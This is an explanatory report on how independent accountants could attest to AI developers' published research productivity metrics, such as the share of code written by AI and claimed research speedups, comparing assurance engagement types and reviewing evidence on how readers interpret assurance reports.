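# Third-party attestation of AI developers' internal research productivity metrics

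## What do AI developers claim about their own research productivity, and who checks it?

Companies that build advanced AI models use them in their own research to write code, launch and monitor experiments, find bugs and analyse results. Several of these companies now publish research productivity metrics, which are figures an AI developer (here the company, not the individual programmer) produces about how much AI contributes to, or speeds up, its own research and engineering.

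Developers' productivity figures bear on how close AI systems are to designing and building their own successors, a prospect usually called recursive self-improvement. Specialists disagree about this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who take the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on its way, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

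AI developers hold much of the evidence needed to check claims about their research productivity, and outsiders see only what the developers release. Readers of company accounts are in a similar position, and have long relied on an independent accountant to examine the figures and sign a report. This is a form of attestation, in which an independent practitioner reports on a claim for which another party is responsible. For research productivity metrics, developers have so far chosen what to measure, done the calculation and published the result themselves.

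### Four families of metric

Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, includes examples of all four main families.

The simplest metric is the share of code that AI writes. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is the share of lines merged to production that the company's attribution software can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic regards the lower figure as conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines and because the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated material that no person typed.

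According to The Decoder, AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025, and human developers then review it. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because one covers merged production lines at an AI company, the other covers new code at a much larger corporation with many other products, and nothing ensures that both count lines the same way. The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure speed, since a team can have a model write four fifths of its code and finish no more software than before.

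Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The same article opens with a slightly different claim, that engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. These baselines are not equivalent, because output per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and then climbed during 2025. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The gap might reflect a difference between the typical and the average engineer, or just loose wording. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It adds that it does not reward staff for line counts, which removes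 one motive for padding them.

The first two metrics allow a rough cross-check. If Claude writes 80% of the lines and each engineer merges eight times as many lines as in 2024, the other 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to be typing more of it than they did then. More plausibly, as Anthropic's caveats suggest, a good part of that 20% is auto-generated text or Claude's work that the software missed.

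A third family of claims relies on staff surveys instead of logs. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. This condition excludes work that nobody would have done without Claude. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Counting all of that time as time saved would greatly inflate the speedup. Anthropic finds the fourfold estimate plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Respondents may not have thought hard about biases in the question, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown that programmers can overestimate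 how much AI helps them.

The last family of metrics is the rate of model improvement, which measures the product of the research rather than the work that goes into it. METR publishes estimates of how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to half. Anthropic says this length has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. On that one measure, AI models are improving about 1.75 times as fast as they used to (7 ÷ 4), but the figure doesn't show why.

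### Labour speedup and progress speedup

The survey measures labour speedup, which is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it. The METR trend measures progress speedup, which is how many times faster a developer's models improve than in an earlier reference period, whatever the cause.

Suppose a laboratory needs ten weeks to turn an idea into a better model, with six weeks of human work and four weeks of waiting for training runs on a fixed stock of chips. If AI lets the staff work four times as fast, their work takes one and a half weeks and the whole cycle takes five and a half. The labour speedup is 4, but the models improve only about 1.8 times as fast (10 ÷ 5.5). Even if the human work took no time, the four-week wait would limit the progress speedup to 2.5.

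The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the process by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Anthropic cites the law and reports that, as Claude produces more code, human review of that code has become a new bottleneck.

The two quantities can also differ in the other direction. A laboratory that buys many more chips and hires heavily might see its models improve twice as fast with no help from AI, which would be a progress speedup of 2 and a labour speedup of 1. Interpreting a progress speedup therefore always requires attribution, which is a judgement, not recorded in any log file, about how much of the speedup AI caused and how much came from hiring, computing power or other factors.

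"Four times the work" can mean more than one thing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses a demanding definition. Under it, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which all its technical employees had no AI assistance but got four hours of work out of every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considers a fourfold speedup in this sense very unlikely. Anthropic's survey question was narrower and covered only output on a certain class of projects, so an employee could sensibly answer "four" and still agree with Redwood.

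Some published multiples compare a single program's running times, which is neither kind of speedup. With each model release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of tests. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. It is mainly useful for comparing models on the same task.

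### OpenAI's milestone and Google DeepMind's finding

In *Research acceleration*, a post of September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached a goal it set the previous fall, an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

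Most of the supporting figures measure how much researchers use agents, not what the agents achieve. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent is a model that works through a task on its own and a workday is eight hours. An agent that runs for eight hours and makes no progress adds as much to that figure as one that succeeds. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

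OpenAI also reports results from an automated classifier, which showed success rates generally rising from January to July, although more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, and the post does not separate out the effect of that growth. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff. The post gives no overall speedup figure, and OpenAI expects the pace of progress to lag behind the metrics it reports. Fortune (2026) was careful to say that the company had met the goal by its own metrics. *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (Gear Live, 2026) states more bluntly that OpenAI chose the target, defined it, measured it and graded its own work.

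Google DeepMind reached a more modest conclusion in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. This is compatible with AI writing three quarters of Google's code because coding is one component of R&D, and the ten-week example shows how a large gain in one component shrinks over the whole cycle.

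DeepMind's next public statement is harder to reconcile with the earlier one. On November 29 the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed within weeks, or the terms may have been used differently. In The News International's account, recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could do all of this autonomously, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet". Because "significant" and "major factor" have no shared definition, an outsider cannot tell whether DeepMind's two statements conflict.

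### A threshold that depends on the figures

Definitions matter more once a company ties its conduct to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI R&D. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, Anthropic meets the threshold if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. The other way to meet it is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions.

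Under the first condition, the company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" on its record "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Progress counts as extended if it lasts at least three model generations. Under the second condition, it must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation" of research, engineering or both, "as opposed to other factors, such as increased headcount, compute, or general productivity". The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

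Anthropic defines doubling in a footnote as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" of baseline progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Because growth compounds, achieving two years of such progress in one year would increase the scale by a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, "since doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". In the ten-week example, a fourfold labour speedup would still fall short of the threshold. After readers found the February version of the policy unclear, Anthropic issued a clearer definition of the R&D threshold in April.

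The test requires a twofold speedup in progress and a judgement about what caused it. The speedup is close to measurable, although the word "expect" allows a forecast. The attribution only has to be plausible, which is a low and imprecise standard.

If Anthropic had a model that crossed the threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, the policy commits it to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The day after the June article appeared, Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A high speedup might please investors, but a high enough one would raise the question of whether the model had crossed the safety threshold. A developer could therefore have reasons to overstate or understate the figure, and even careful staff could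 unintentionally choose a convenient definition.

### What an attestation consists of

An attestation has three parties. The developer is responsible for the claim. The practitioner, a person or firm independent of the developer, examines the claim and signs a report. The readers, whether investors, regulators or the public, rely on that report because they cannot inspect the records themselves.

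In an attestation of a claim such as Anthropic's 80%, the subject matter is the code that the company merged in the period. The criteria are the written rules for calculating the percentage, including which repositories count, how to treat auto-generated lines, and who gets credit for a line that Claude drafted and an engineer rewrote. Evidence might include merge records, logs of Claude's sessions, the attribution software itself, and a sample of lines that the practitioner traces back by hand. The practitioner's report then sets out the claim, the criteria, the work done, and a conclusion, with a level of assurance that depends on the type of engagement.

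How much an attestation can establish depends largely on the criteria. A practitioner could confirm that Anthropic applied its counting rule correctly, and the reader would know what the 80% meant. But a practitioner could do little to check DeepMind's claim of "a major factor" until DeepMind defined the term.

Neither Anthropic's June article nor OpenAI's September post includes a practitioner's report. The Gemini report has headings for independent external testing in its sections on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and manipulation, but not in its section on AI R&D acceleration.

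Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, which periodically assess the dangers of its models. Reviewers see a version with few or no redactions and publish comments on the strength of its reasoning. The policy does not call for them to recompute the underlying figures, and Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment because "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". Review is compulsory when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests it, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the R&D threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed that threshold.

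## What would each kind of assurance engagement promise?

A developer that hires a practitioner to examine one of its claims must choose among four kinds of report, any of which the developer could describe in a press release as "independent verification". The practitioner can give an opinion that the claim is right, report finding no serious errors, list the results of agreed checks, or give an opinion on the company's record-keeping but not on the claim.

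The main international rules come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt or adapt. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), usually called ISAE 3000 (Revised), would fit a claim about AI research. In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes its own attestation standards. The list in O'Reilly's *AT-C Preface* includes AT-C 105, on concepts common to every engagement, 205 on examinations, 210 on reviews and 215 on agreed-upon procedures. An examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance, which are also the two levels in the international standard. (The "AI Assurance Levels" that some researchers have proposed for audits of AI companies are a separate scale.)

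If an outside evaluator calculated a developer's speedup from raw data instead of checking the developer's own figure, accountants would call the work a direct engagement.

This section compares the options using a hypothetical developer that claims "AI wrote 80% of our merged code" for April to June and publishes its rules for counting lines. The comparison assumes that these rules are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, as the IAASB requires of such criteria.

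### Reasonable assurance

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the kind auditors perform on companies' annual accounts, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. The IAASB sets no percentage for that level and leaves it to the practitioner's judgement.

The practitioner first has to understand how the developer produces the number. This means learning which systems record who wrote each line, evaluating the design of the checks on those systems, and confirming that the checks exist by doing more than asking the staff who run them. The practitioner then identifies where a serious error could arise. The attribution software might credit AI with lines that an engineer pasted in, or the count might leave out a repository where people still write most of the code. The practitioner designs tests for each risk and changes the plan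 if the evidence contradicts the first assessment.

The IAASB also requires the practitioner to test whether the controls worked in practice if the practitioner plans to rely on them, or if no other kind of test could supply enough evidence. Code attribution may well meet the second condition, because a merged line looks the same whoever wrote it, and the only record of its author may be a log created by the developer's own software.

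Before signing, the practitioner asks the developer to state in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The practitioner also has to read the rest of any document that contains the attested figure. If a post set the 80% beside a claim that research now runs four times as fast, the opinion would not cover the fourfold claim. But a practitioner who noticed that the two were materially inconsistent, or that the fourfold claim was wrong, would have to raise it with the developer.

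The opinion takes a positive form. For the code claim it might read:

> In our opinion, the company's statement that AI wrote 80% of the code it merged from April to June complies, in all material respects, with its published counting rules.

A reader can rely on the figure as a correct count under the criteria. Readers can include the general public if the criteria are available to them. If the developer wrote the criteria for a special purpose, the practitioner must warn readers that the figure may not suit other purposes.

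The opinion also becomes less useful over time, because the practitioner has no duty to do further work after signing and the share of code that AI writes has been rising fast. A reader could learn little about December from an opinion on April to June.

Few accountants could check an attribution system unaided, so the engagement would probably need outside experts in software and machine learning. The practitioner has to evaluate the experts' competence and objectivity, ask about interests that might bias them, and still take full responsibility for the opinion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using experts, effective December 15, 2026.

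### Limited assurance

For limited assurance, the practitioner identifies the areas where a material error is likely and does less work on them than for reasonable assurance. The IAASB expects the practitioner to rely more on questioning staff and on analytical checks, such as comparing a figure with earlier quarters. Samples can be smaller, and a trend check may show only whether a number moves in the expected direction. For the 80% claim, a practitioner might ask engineers how the attribution software works, recalculate the percentage from a summary table, and check that the share rose as staff used coding agents more.

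The AICPA has proposed changes to its attestation standards that would make the difference in effort between an examination and a review more explicit. It asked for comments by June 30, 2026. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, AICPA staff explain that the new AT-C 210 would not require a practitioner doing a review to obtain evidence that the information used is accurate and complete, though questioning the company's staff would still not be enough on its own. Under the proposal, a practitioner could review the 80% figure by checking the arithmetic on a log export that nobody had traced back to its source.

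The conclusion takes a negative form:

> We carried out the limited procedures described above, and nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the 80% figure departs materially from the company's published counting rules.

How much comfort limited assurance gives depends on how thorough the practitioner's work was. At minimum, the IAASB requires only that the work be likely to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". At most, the assurance falls just short of reasonable assurance. Because this range is so wide, the practitioner has to summarise the procedures and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The same people may rely on either kind of report, but with limited assurance they need to read the summary of the work to know what they are relying on.

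A practitioner who finds signs of a material error must keep working beyond the planned procedures until they can either dismiss the concern or confirm the error. A developer also can't avoid failing an examination simply by asking to switch to a review partway through. The practitioner may agree to the change only if there is a reasonable justification, and must still take account of the evidence already gathered.

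If AI developers follow the pattern of sustainability reporting, most will buy limited assurance. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 66% of the S&P 500 companies that issued sustainability reports for 2023 paid for assurance on at least part of them. Among companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, fewer than one in ten of those reporting chose reasonable assurance.

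### Materiality and modified conclusions

Both conclusions above depend on the word "material". An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision. The practitioner considers materiality when planning the work and again when judging any errors or omissions found.

Suppose the developer merged 10 million lines and credited 8 million of them to AI, and the practitioner decides that an error of two percentage points, or 200,000 lines, would matter to readers. The practitioner finds that the software credited AI with 150,000 lines that engineers wrote, and that a faulty log credited it with another 100,000. Neither error is material alone, but together they overstate AI's share by a material 2.5 points, and the true share is 77.5%. The IAASB requires practitioners to add up uncorrected errors, leaving out only the clearly trivial ones. If the developer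 changes its claim to 77.5%, the practitioner can give a clean opinion on the new figure.

Other metrics might need a much tighter tolerance. If a company reported a progress speedup of 1.95 when the correct figure was 2.05, the error would be only about 5%. An investor might ignore it, but anyone checking whether the company had reached a twofold threshold like Anthropic's would get the wrong answer.

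A practitioner who can't give a clean conclusion has to give a modified one. Its form depends on what went wrong and how far the effects spread.

| Problem | Effects are material but contained | Effects are material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The figure contains an error that the developer won't correct | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The practitioner could not get the evidence needed (a scope limitation) | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion, or withdrawal |

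A qualified conclusion contains the words "except for". If the developer withheld the logs of one repository, the practitioner might accept the 80% figure except for the possible effects of that repository. In an adverse conclusion, the practitioner finds that the figure is wrong as a whole. This might happen if the rules required counting individual lines, but the developer credited AI with every line in any file that AI had edited. In a disclaimer, the practitioner gives no conclusion, perhaps because the developer deleted the session logs for the whole quarter. A practitioner who lacks evidence and also knows of a material error has to describe both.

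Unless the law requires it, the IAASB forbids a practitioner to accept an assurance engagement on terms that are likely to result in a disclaimer. A developer that rules out access to the logs from the start to protect its secrets may therefore be unable to hire a practitioner for such an engagement.

American rules on reviews have been stricter but less informative to readers. A practitioner who could not get enough evidence had to withdraw, so readers got no report and might not have known that a review had been attempted. The AICPA's proposals would allow a qualified conclusion in such cases. According to the Journal of Accountancy article, the practitioner should still withdraw if the possible effects are pervasive, and should disclaim only when withdrawal is impracticable.

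### Agreed-upon procedures

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner and the client agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the result of each. The IAASB says that regulators, funding bodies and creditors ask for these reports, for example to support a loan or grant application. The current international standard, the IAASB's ISRS 4400 (Revised), *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, applies to engagements whose terms were agreed on or after January 1, 2022.

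The practitioner doesn't have to decide whether the evidence is sufficient for a conclusion, because there is no conclusion. For this reason the IAASB does not class the work as assurance. The AICPA does count it as attestation, and it is one of the four types of engagement to which O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms* refers. On the code claim, the practitioner might write:

> We drew 400 merged changes at random from the company's list. The recorded author matched the session log for 389 of them and differed for 7. The company had no log for the other 4.

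An agreed-upon procedures report is more informative than an opinion for a reader who can interpret its findings. The practitioner takes no position on whether 11 problem cases in 400 are a lot, whether the company's list was complete, or whether a match with the session log proves authorship, so the reader has to decide. The procedures, such as a comparison or a recalculation, also have to produce findings that two competent people would agree on, so "assess whether AI made the team faster" would not qualify.

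The usefulness of the report depends largely on who chooses the procedures. A developer choosing alone could pick checks it already knew it would pass, while a regulator or large investor could ask for checks on whatever worried it most. The client confirms that the procedures suit its own purpose, which may differ from another reader's.

Independence rules also vary. *AT Section 201*, from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, requires the practitioner to be independent, as does the AICPA's standard. ISRS 4400 does not always require independence, but the practitioner must disclose whether a requirement applied. Under the older American approach, only the "specified parties" who had agreed to the procedures could use the report. Current standards allow wider circulation, but a general reader would still struggle to use a list of findings without a conclusion.

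### Reports on controls

A control attestation covers the systems that produce information. Such attestations developed largely because of outsourcing. A company that pays a contractor to run its payroll needs to know that the contractor's systems work, and so does the company's auditor. The international standard ISAE 3402 and its American counterpart, AT-C 320, cover contractors' controls that affect their customers' financial statements. SOC 2, an AICPA framework that cloud-computing customers often ask about, covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, though a company can choose to include only some of these categories.

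The relevant SOC 2 category for the code claim would be processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A SOC 2 report on security alone might persuade a customer to trust the developer with its files, but it wouldn't cover how the developer counts lines of code. ISAE 3402 would be a poor fit because a developer's coding statistics don't affect its customers' financial accounts. A practitioner could instead examine the controls over line counting under the general standards, ISAE 3000 or AT-C 205.

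Control reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the practitioner examines the company's description of its system and gives an opinion on whether the controls are in place and suitably designed on a particular date. The evidence might include the attribution software's settings, its access permissions and one or two lines of code followed through the system. For a Type 2 report, the practitioner also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually of several months, and lists the tests and any failures. On the code claim, a Type 2 opinion might read:

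> In our opinion, the company's controls over code attribution were suitably designed, and operated effectively from April to June, to give reasonable assurance that its software credited each merged line according to the published rules.

A Type 1 opinion would cover the design of the controls as of June 30, but not whether they had operated effectively. If an engineer had switched off a faulty check in May and restored it before the practitioner's visit, a Type 1 report might well miss the lapse.

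Neither opinion contains the 80% figure. Even with perfect attribution, an employee could publish an old number, or calculate the share only for repositories where AI does most of the work. SOC 2 reports also normally go to customers and others who know enough about the system to interpret the tests. The general public can get only a shorter version, SOC 3.

Investment firms have long dealt with the fact that sound procedures don't guarantee a correct number. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), voluntary rules that the CFA Institute maintains, govern how these firms calculate and present their returns. A firm that claims to follow the standards can hire an independent verifier to test whether it has designed its policies and procedures to comply with them and applied them firm-wide. Verification gives no assurance about any particular performance report, and a verified firm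 has to disclose that limit. An investor who wants assurance on one strategy's returns needs a separate performance examination.

Verification is useful despite this limit because GIPS restricts a firm's choices. The firm has to assign every fee-paying account over which it has investment discretion to at least one composite, a group of accounts with a similar strategy, so it can't leave out the clients who lost money. A developer could adopt similar rules about which repositories and months count towards its figures, and a practitioner could verify that it followed them. That would make cherry-picking harder, although the practitioner wouldn't be vouching for the 80% figure. For a company that publishes dozens of metrics every month, verification might also cost less than examining each one, with separate examinations kept for the few figures that matter most.

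### What readers make of the levels

The careful wording of these reports is wasted if readers treat every kind of assurance as a stamp of approval. Accounting researchers have tested whether readers do this, using made-up companies and mostly sustainability reports. None of the experiments below involved AI, but participants similarly had to decide how far to trust a company's non-financial claim after reading an assurance report.

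An early experiment, *Assurance of sustainability reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009), found that assurance made a report seem more reliable, but that the level of assurance had no significant effect overall. Level mattered only in combination with the provider. Readers trusted reasonable assurance more from a top accountancy firm than from a specialist consultant, but made no such distinction for limited assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues cite this among studies in which readers distinguished the levels, though the experiment supports that only in part.

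Sheldon and Jenkins (2020) tested whether assurance makes companies' environmental reports more believable. They recruited 153 people with general business knowledge through an online work platform. Each read about a company whose greenhouse gas performance was better or worse than average, with no assurance, limited assurance or reasonable assurance, which is the stronger level. When performance was better than average, limited assurance made the report significantly more believable than no assurance did, but reasonable assurance did not. This result may be partly chance, because each of the six groups had only about 25 people. Still, it gives no sign that ordinary readers value reasonable assurance more than limited assurance.

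People are better at telling limited from reasonable assurance when an experimenter makes them pay attention. Bhaskar and colleagues gave a company's disclosure about its water use to 117 MBA students, as stand-ins for non-professional investors, and to 110 experienced auditors. Participants had to answer questions about the assurance report correctly before rating their confidence in the disclosure on an 11-point scale. With reasonable assurance, the auditors averaged 7.52 and the students 7.38. With limited assurance, the auditors averaged 5.80 and the students 6.49. The students noticed the difference, but they marked the limited-assurance report down only about half as much as the auditors did.

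The auditors' ratings are a benchmark of professional opinion and don't measure how often assured figures are wrong. Even so, the auditors know what the work involves, and the students, who had to pass an attention check, read the report under better conditions than most members of the public would, such as a journalist skimming a developer's announcement.

Quick and Yalçin (2025), in *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, collected 237 responses from financial analysts in Turkey. When asked whether the company's anti-corruption report had any assurance, 84 analysts (35%) answered incorrectly. Another 37 misidentified who had provided it. The main results are based on the remaining 116, who did perceive reasonable assurance as stronger than limited assurance. On a seven-point scale, trust in the report averaged 3.5 with no assurance, about 4.7 with limited assurance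 and about 5.3 with reasonable assurance. The increase from no assurance to limited assurance was about twice the increase from limited to reasonable.

In an Egyptian experiment, *Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026), 39 of 87 business students were excluded because they failed to identify the level of assurance they were shown, even though the materials began by explaining the terms. The other 48 reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance than to limited assurance, but they had all seen the limited version first, which made the contrast hard to miss. The experiment therefore doesn't show how they would have reacted to one report on its own. Studies that drop inattentive participants can show what readers are capable of, but the excluded 45% may be a better guide to how the public would read a developer's blog post.

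Professional readers sometimes view weak assurance less favorably than none. In an experiment by Rivière-Giordano, Giordano-Spring and Cho (2018), 108 financial analysts in France were less likely to recommend a company with a low level of assurance on its environmental disclosures than one with no assurance. A developer that bought the cheaper report to impress investors could put off the best informed of them.

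This evidence favours reasonable assurance for any headline figure aimed at the public. If ordinary readers trust an assured number about equally at either level, it should get the more thorough check, even though the experiments don't show that those readers would appreciate the extra work. The case for limited assurance is stronger when the readers are specialists, or when a developer is having a metric checked for the first time and its records aren't yet good enough for an examination.

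Better wording might help with the rest. Sheldon and Jenkins describe Low and Boo's earlier finding that less-informed readers could tell the levels of assurance apart when the report explicitly contrasted them. American practitioners already mention reasonable assurance in their limited assurance reports, but don't mention limited assurance in their reasonable assurance reports. A developer could put the contrast next to the figure in its own announcement, where more people would see it.

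The IAASB also lets a practitioner give different levels of assurance on different parts of the same information. A developer could obtain reasonable assurance on its code share and limited assurance on a staff survey. Publishing the two conclusions in separate reports would be safer, because many participants in these experiments lost track of even a single level.

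## Which productivity metrics could be attested at all?

Before accepting an assurance engagement, a practitioner has to decide whether anybody could examine the claim. The IAASB requires subject matter that people can identify and measure consistently, and criteria with five qualities. Relevant criteria produce information that helps readers make decisions, and complete criteria omit nothing that could change those decisions. Reliable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria are free from bias, and understandable criteria produce information the intended readers can follow.

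Under the IAASB's rules, subject matter that is unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance, so a developer can't make an unsuitable claim attestable by choosing the weaker level. The AUASB's *Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements*, the Australian version of an international standard on emissions, applies the same rule to criteria.

The developer can make a narrower claim, though. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the practitioner may report on that aspect and make clear that the report doesn't cover the rest. A practitioner can check the claim "the median of 130 answers to this question was four" by counting the answers, even if no practitioner could attest to "our researchers work four times as fast."

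### Code counts

The share of code that AI writes is the published metric most like an ordinary audit subject. A developer can write down a counting rule, and two practitioners who apply it to the same merge records should get about the same number. The main technical difficulty is that people and AI often write parts of the same file. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) notes that companies may have to build systems to track which parts AI wrote, and mentions a labelling standard that the software company Cursor has proposed.

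Relevance is a bigger problem than reliability because the share measures how widely a developer uses AI, not how fast its research goes. The IAASB considers criteria written for one engagement unsuitable if the result would mislead its readers. A practitioner might therefore accept the 80% figure in a table about tool use but reject it under a headline about acceleration.

To measure code per engineer, a developer must also decide who counts as an engineer and which earlier period to compare with. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports that Anthropic's graph treats anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months as an active contributor. The average would fall if salespeople started merging small scripts and rise if occasional contributors stopped, even if nobody worked faster or slower. Kwa thinks this effect is unlikely to be large at Anthropic, but the choice of whom to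 count can matter a great deal elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group, found that 497 accounts had contributed to OpenAI's public Codex repository, and based its analysis on the 41 with official collaborator status. Dividing the repository's whole output by 41 instead of 497 would make the per-person figure about twelve times as high.

An eightfold increase also compares two periods, so the practitioner needs good evidence for both. If the practitioner's conclusion covers earlier figures, the AUASB's standard requires them to check that the company used consistent methods or disclosed the changes. Old merge records probably survive, but a line of code may not represent the same amount of work as it did in 2024. Kwa cites data from an early-2025 METR trial in which ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without. With AI allowed, they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per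 completed change (a 95% confidence interval).

### Controlled trials

That trial is better known for showing that self-reports, even from experienced people, can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools are now out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of AI's effect today.

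METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). In its February update, METR (2026) called these results an unreliable signal and said they probably understate the benefit of AI.

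The main problem was selection, because some developers refused to join rather than do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Time was also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports METR's concern about missing tasks. TFD estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the ones they were most tempted to withhold.

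A trial can have excellent criteria because the researchers write the protocol in advance and log every random assignment. A practitioner could give reasonable assurance that a developer followed its protocol and reported every result. But METR's second trial would have received a clean opinion of this kind, even though METR itself doesn't trust the result.

METR is considering other designs, including shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning AI access by person instead of by task. Assigning it by person would reduce the problem of withheld tasks but make recruitment harder. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes reusing tasks that people have already completed without AI and paying engineers to do them with the latest coding agent. Fifty tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000 per new model. Nobody would have to give up AI, but the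 engineers would need to be about as skilled as the people who first did the tasks.

### Staff surveys

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on people's guesses. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of the work, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", the median answers were between 1.4 and 2.

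Two of the value questions were supposed to be equivalent. One asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and the other asked what fraction of the value would have remained. Someone who answers "twice as long" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but METR found a meaningful gap between the two sets of answers. The measure therefore looks unreliable by the IAASB's definition, since a developer could change its headline number by rewording the question.

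METR also cautions that only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and that its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave answers of ten or more on at least two value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The IAASB rules out criteria that consist of vague "judgments of an individual's experiences", so a practitioner could not attest to a speedup that staff only feel. A practitioner could attest to the tally of staff's survey answers, by checking who received the survey, whether the developer counted every response, and whether it published the exact question. The reported speedup also depends on which average the developer uses. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd reports that Anthropic's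 researchers gave estimates of their gain from Claude Opus 4.6 with a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x.

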